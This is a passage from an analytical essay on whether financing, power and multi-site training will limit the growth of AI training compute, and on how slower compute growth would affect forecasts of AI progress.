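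Amazon's free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, fell from about $26 billion to $1.2 billion in a year, according to The Next Web's *Big Tech’s AI spending is catching up with its cash flow*. Analysts' forecasts of the big cloud companies' AI spending in 2026 rose from $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July. Alphabet has raised $85 billion by selling shares, according to The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout*.

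There is a good argument that outside investors can fill the gap. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind Anthropic's data centres, much of it arranged when the company's revenue was far smaller. In the largest deal, investors committed $34.5 billion to a company set up to buy Google's TPUs and lease them to Anthropic for five years. The lease payments repay the debt. If Anthropic stops paying, investors can recover money from the sale of the equipment, and Broadcom, which supplies the chips, covers most of any remaining loss on $30 billion of the debt. Google similarly backs loans for the buildings.

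Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit, but the debt terms suggest that lenders are somewhat cautious. They accepted 5.75% interest on most of the debt that Broadcom supports but asked for 8.5% on the $4.5 billion it doesn't, which is also last in line for repayment. They were relying mostly on Broadcom's credit, which is also limited. The partners want to finance more than 20 GW this way by 2028. On the same terms, that could take up to $690 billion of debt and leave Broadcom liable for as much as $580 billion.

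The Information describes capital as the main bottleneck in its introduction to a panel with executives from Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda. Those companies rent out AI chips and have more trouble borrowing than Google because they are much smaller, so finance may already limit them without limiting the largest developers. Nvidia's Jensen Huang has estimated that a gigawatt can cost up to $50 billion. At that price, Pilz and colleagues' 9 GW machine would cost $450 billion, compared with the $290 billion they expect for the hardware and buildings.

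Epoch AI published its analysis of Anthropic's debt in August 2026, before AI shares fell sharply. An index of chip makers lost about a quarter of its value in October and November. Lower share prices make it more expensive to raise money by selling shares and may make lenders more careful, but they don't stop construction that companies have already paid for. Sites take about two years to build, so spending cuts made now would mostly affect those due in late 2028 or after.

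Investors may also slow down without a crash. Few will commit a trillion dollars before seeing what the last hundred billion earned, and larger projects take longer to show results. Epoch AI's best guess is that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year between starting a project and using it. OpenAI's stock of computing hardware was worth about $15 billion in 2025. If it grows 2.2 times per step, and each step would otherwise take a year, the lead time lengthens by about four months per step, so the first step takes 16 months, the second 20 and so on. After five steps the delays add up to five years, so Epoch AI moved its date for a trillion-dollar stock from about 2030 to about 2035, though it says the effect could be half as large.

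Some projects are moving faster than this model suggests. Epoch AI expected Meta's Hyperion in late 2029 or 2030 when it published the estimate, but by June 2026 it projected January 2028. A developer can also keep scaling up its largest run for a while by moving chips from other work. Epoch AI thought this could sustain fivefold growth in training compute for another one or two years.

### Training across several sites

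A developer that can't get enough power in one place could train a model on several sites at once. In the simplest method, which Google used for Gemini 2.5, each site processes different text and the sites then combine their gradients. They have to do this after every batch, but the amount of data they send depends on the size of the model, not on how much text each site has processed.

Epoch AI worked through a hypothetical run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP on 10 GW, about 100 times the size of Grok 4's. It imagined 23 sites near American gas-fired power plants with spare capacity, joined by 4,800 kilometres of fibre:

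1. The model has 72 trillion parameters, 4 trillion of them active for each token, and trains on 2,000 trillion tokens.
2. The largest useful batch is about 1.1 billion tokens, so training takes about 1.8 million updates.
3. To finish in 100 days, the sites have to complete an update every 4.8 seconds.
4. Light takes about 24 milliseconds to travel the length of the fibre.
5. At 16 bits each, the gradients take up about 1.15 petabits. A link that carries 6 petabits a second sends them in about 0.19 seconds.

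Exchanging the gradients takes about 0.22 seconds, less than 5% of the time for each update. The links would carry 30 times as much data as one of the large cables under the Atlantic, but Epoch AI estimates the network would cost $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of the buildings. In one second, an ordinary business internet connection could exchange the gradients of a model with only about 560 million parameters.

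Developers have split training across data centres, but at a much smaller scale. Google trained Gemini 2.5 across buildings that were close together. Nvidia tested the method on a model with 340 billion parameters, using two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart. Microsoft has signed fibre deals worth more than $10 billion to connect its data centres, according to an analyst quoted in Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare*. No one has publicly reported a frontier run on a dozen distant sites, so Epoch AI's design still rests on calculations.

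Training a model across distant sites adds points of failure, and the fibre network linking them needs permits from many states. Sites that exchange data only once per update can't use training methods that need constant communication between all the chips. Epoch AI expects companies to build single sites as large as they can and to split training across sites only beyond about 10 GW. Reinforcement learning is better suited to separate sites because copies of the model can generate attempts independently.

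Linking sites could close the gap between the computing power training runs need and what the largest site can supply, but only for a few years. In June 2026 Epoch AI's database listed seven sites for OpenAI, some shared with Microsoft, that should together have about 5.3 million H100-equivalents by January 2028. That is only 1.4 times Hyperion's capacity, or about one year of the missing growth. The database misses many sites, so the true total is probably higher. Once a developer has linked all its sites, it can train larger models only by adding capacity, lengthening its runs or using its chips better.

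### Would supercomputing research move these limits?

The public research programmes aim to save energy. On a site with a fixed power supply, chips that use half the energy per operation double the computing speed. But the forecasts already assume steady progress of this kind. Epoch AI estimates that the energy efficiency of AI hardware improves by roughly 40% a year.

RIKEN's FugakuNEXT, a leading public design, targets 150 exaFLOP/s in FP16 at 40 megawatts, or about 3.8 trillion FLOP/s per watt. That would be a little over three times the efficiency of Colossus 2, at about 1.2 trillion, by about 2030, which is what an improvement of 40% a year would produce anyway. The match isn't surprising, because Nvidia will supply FugakuNEXT's GPUs as well.

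Optical links inside the chip package could save some of the energy that chips use to exchange data. Epoch AI finds that GPUs use only about 40% of the power in an AI data centre. The rest includes other processors, network equipment, cooling and losses in power conversion, so optical links can reduce only part of it. They might help more by keeping chips from waiting for data. If faster networks raised utilisation from 35% to 70%, the same site could train a model with twice as much computation.

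If training compute grows fivefold a year, a breakthrough that doubled either efficiency or utilisation would delay a power limit by only about five months. The hundredfold saving that Dongarra, Reed and Gannon propose would delay it by almost three years, but they measure that saving per scientific result and get part of it by replacing simulations with AI models. Frontier training has no comparable simulations to replace.

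### Compute as an input to forecasts of AI progress

Compute is attractive to forecasters because it depends on data centres, which are physical and slow to build. Satellite images can show a data centre under construction long before anyone trains a model there. Plans and build times give a fairly good idea of how large the largest site will be through early 2028. Its size after that depends on decisions that investors haven't made yet.

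Forecasters often combine training compute and progress in algorithms into a measure called "effective compute." If compute grows fivefold a year and better algorithms get three times as much from each FLOP, effective compute grows 15-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, about 60% of that growth comes from compute. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve two- to sixfold a year. Compute's share is 70% at the low end of that range and 47% at the high end.

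Slower growth in compute would therefore slow progress without stopping it:

| Growth in training compute | Growth in effective compute | Time for a hundredfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 5 times a year | 15 times | 20 months |
| 2.5 times a year | 7.5 times | 27 months |
| 1.49 times a year (flat spending) | 4.5 times | 37 months |

The last row assumes that developers spend the same amount on each new run and gain only from the 49% annual improvement in chip performance per dollar. The table probably understates the slowdown, because developers with fewer spare chips run fewer experiments to find better algorithms, so that progress might slow too.

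*Slowdown After 2028*, an essay on the forum GreaterWrong, gives a pessimistic version of this argument, predicting that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029. An increase like that of the six years after ChatGPT would then take 20 to 25 years. The arithmetic is reasonable if spending levels off, since on a logarithmic scale growth of 1.49 times a year is a quarter as fast as fivefold annual growth. The essay also warns that natural text will run out around the same time and that reasoning training may mostly draw out abilities the model already has. The claim about reasoning training is much less certain. If it is wrong, developers could keep improving models through reinforcement learning without a larger pre-training run.

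Recent models support the objection that training compute isn't the main thing to watch. Since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by 14 points a year, while models without reasoning training have improved by 6. Scores kept rising in the year after Grok 4, although nobody is publicly known to have trained a model with more compute. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than a fifth of Grok 4's training compute.

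Developers can also get more from a model after training by letting it reason for longer or by running many copies as agents, but this still takes chips. In May 2026, Epoch AI found in *AI scaling* that demand for tokens seemed to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. A developer's total capacity is a better input to a forecast than the size of its largest run, because it covers experiments, reinforcement learning and use as well as pre-training. Spending is one way to track that capacity. Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, and neither rate can continue for long without a much larger supply of chips.
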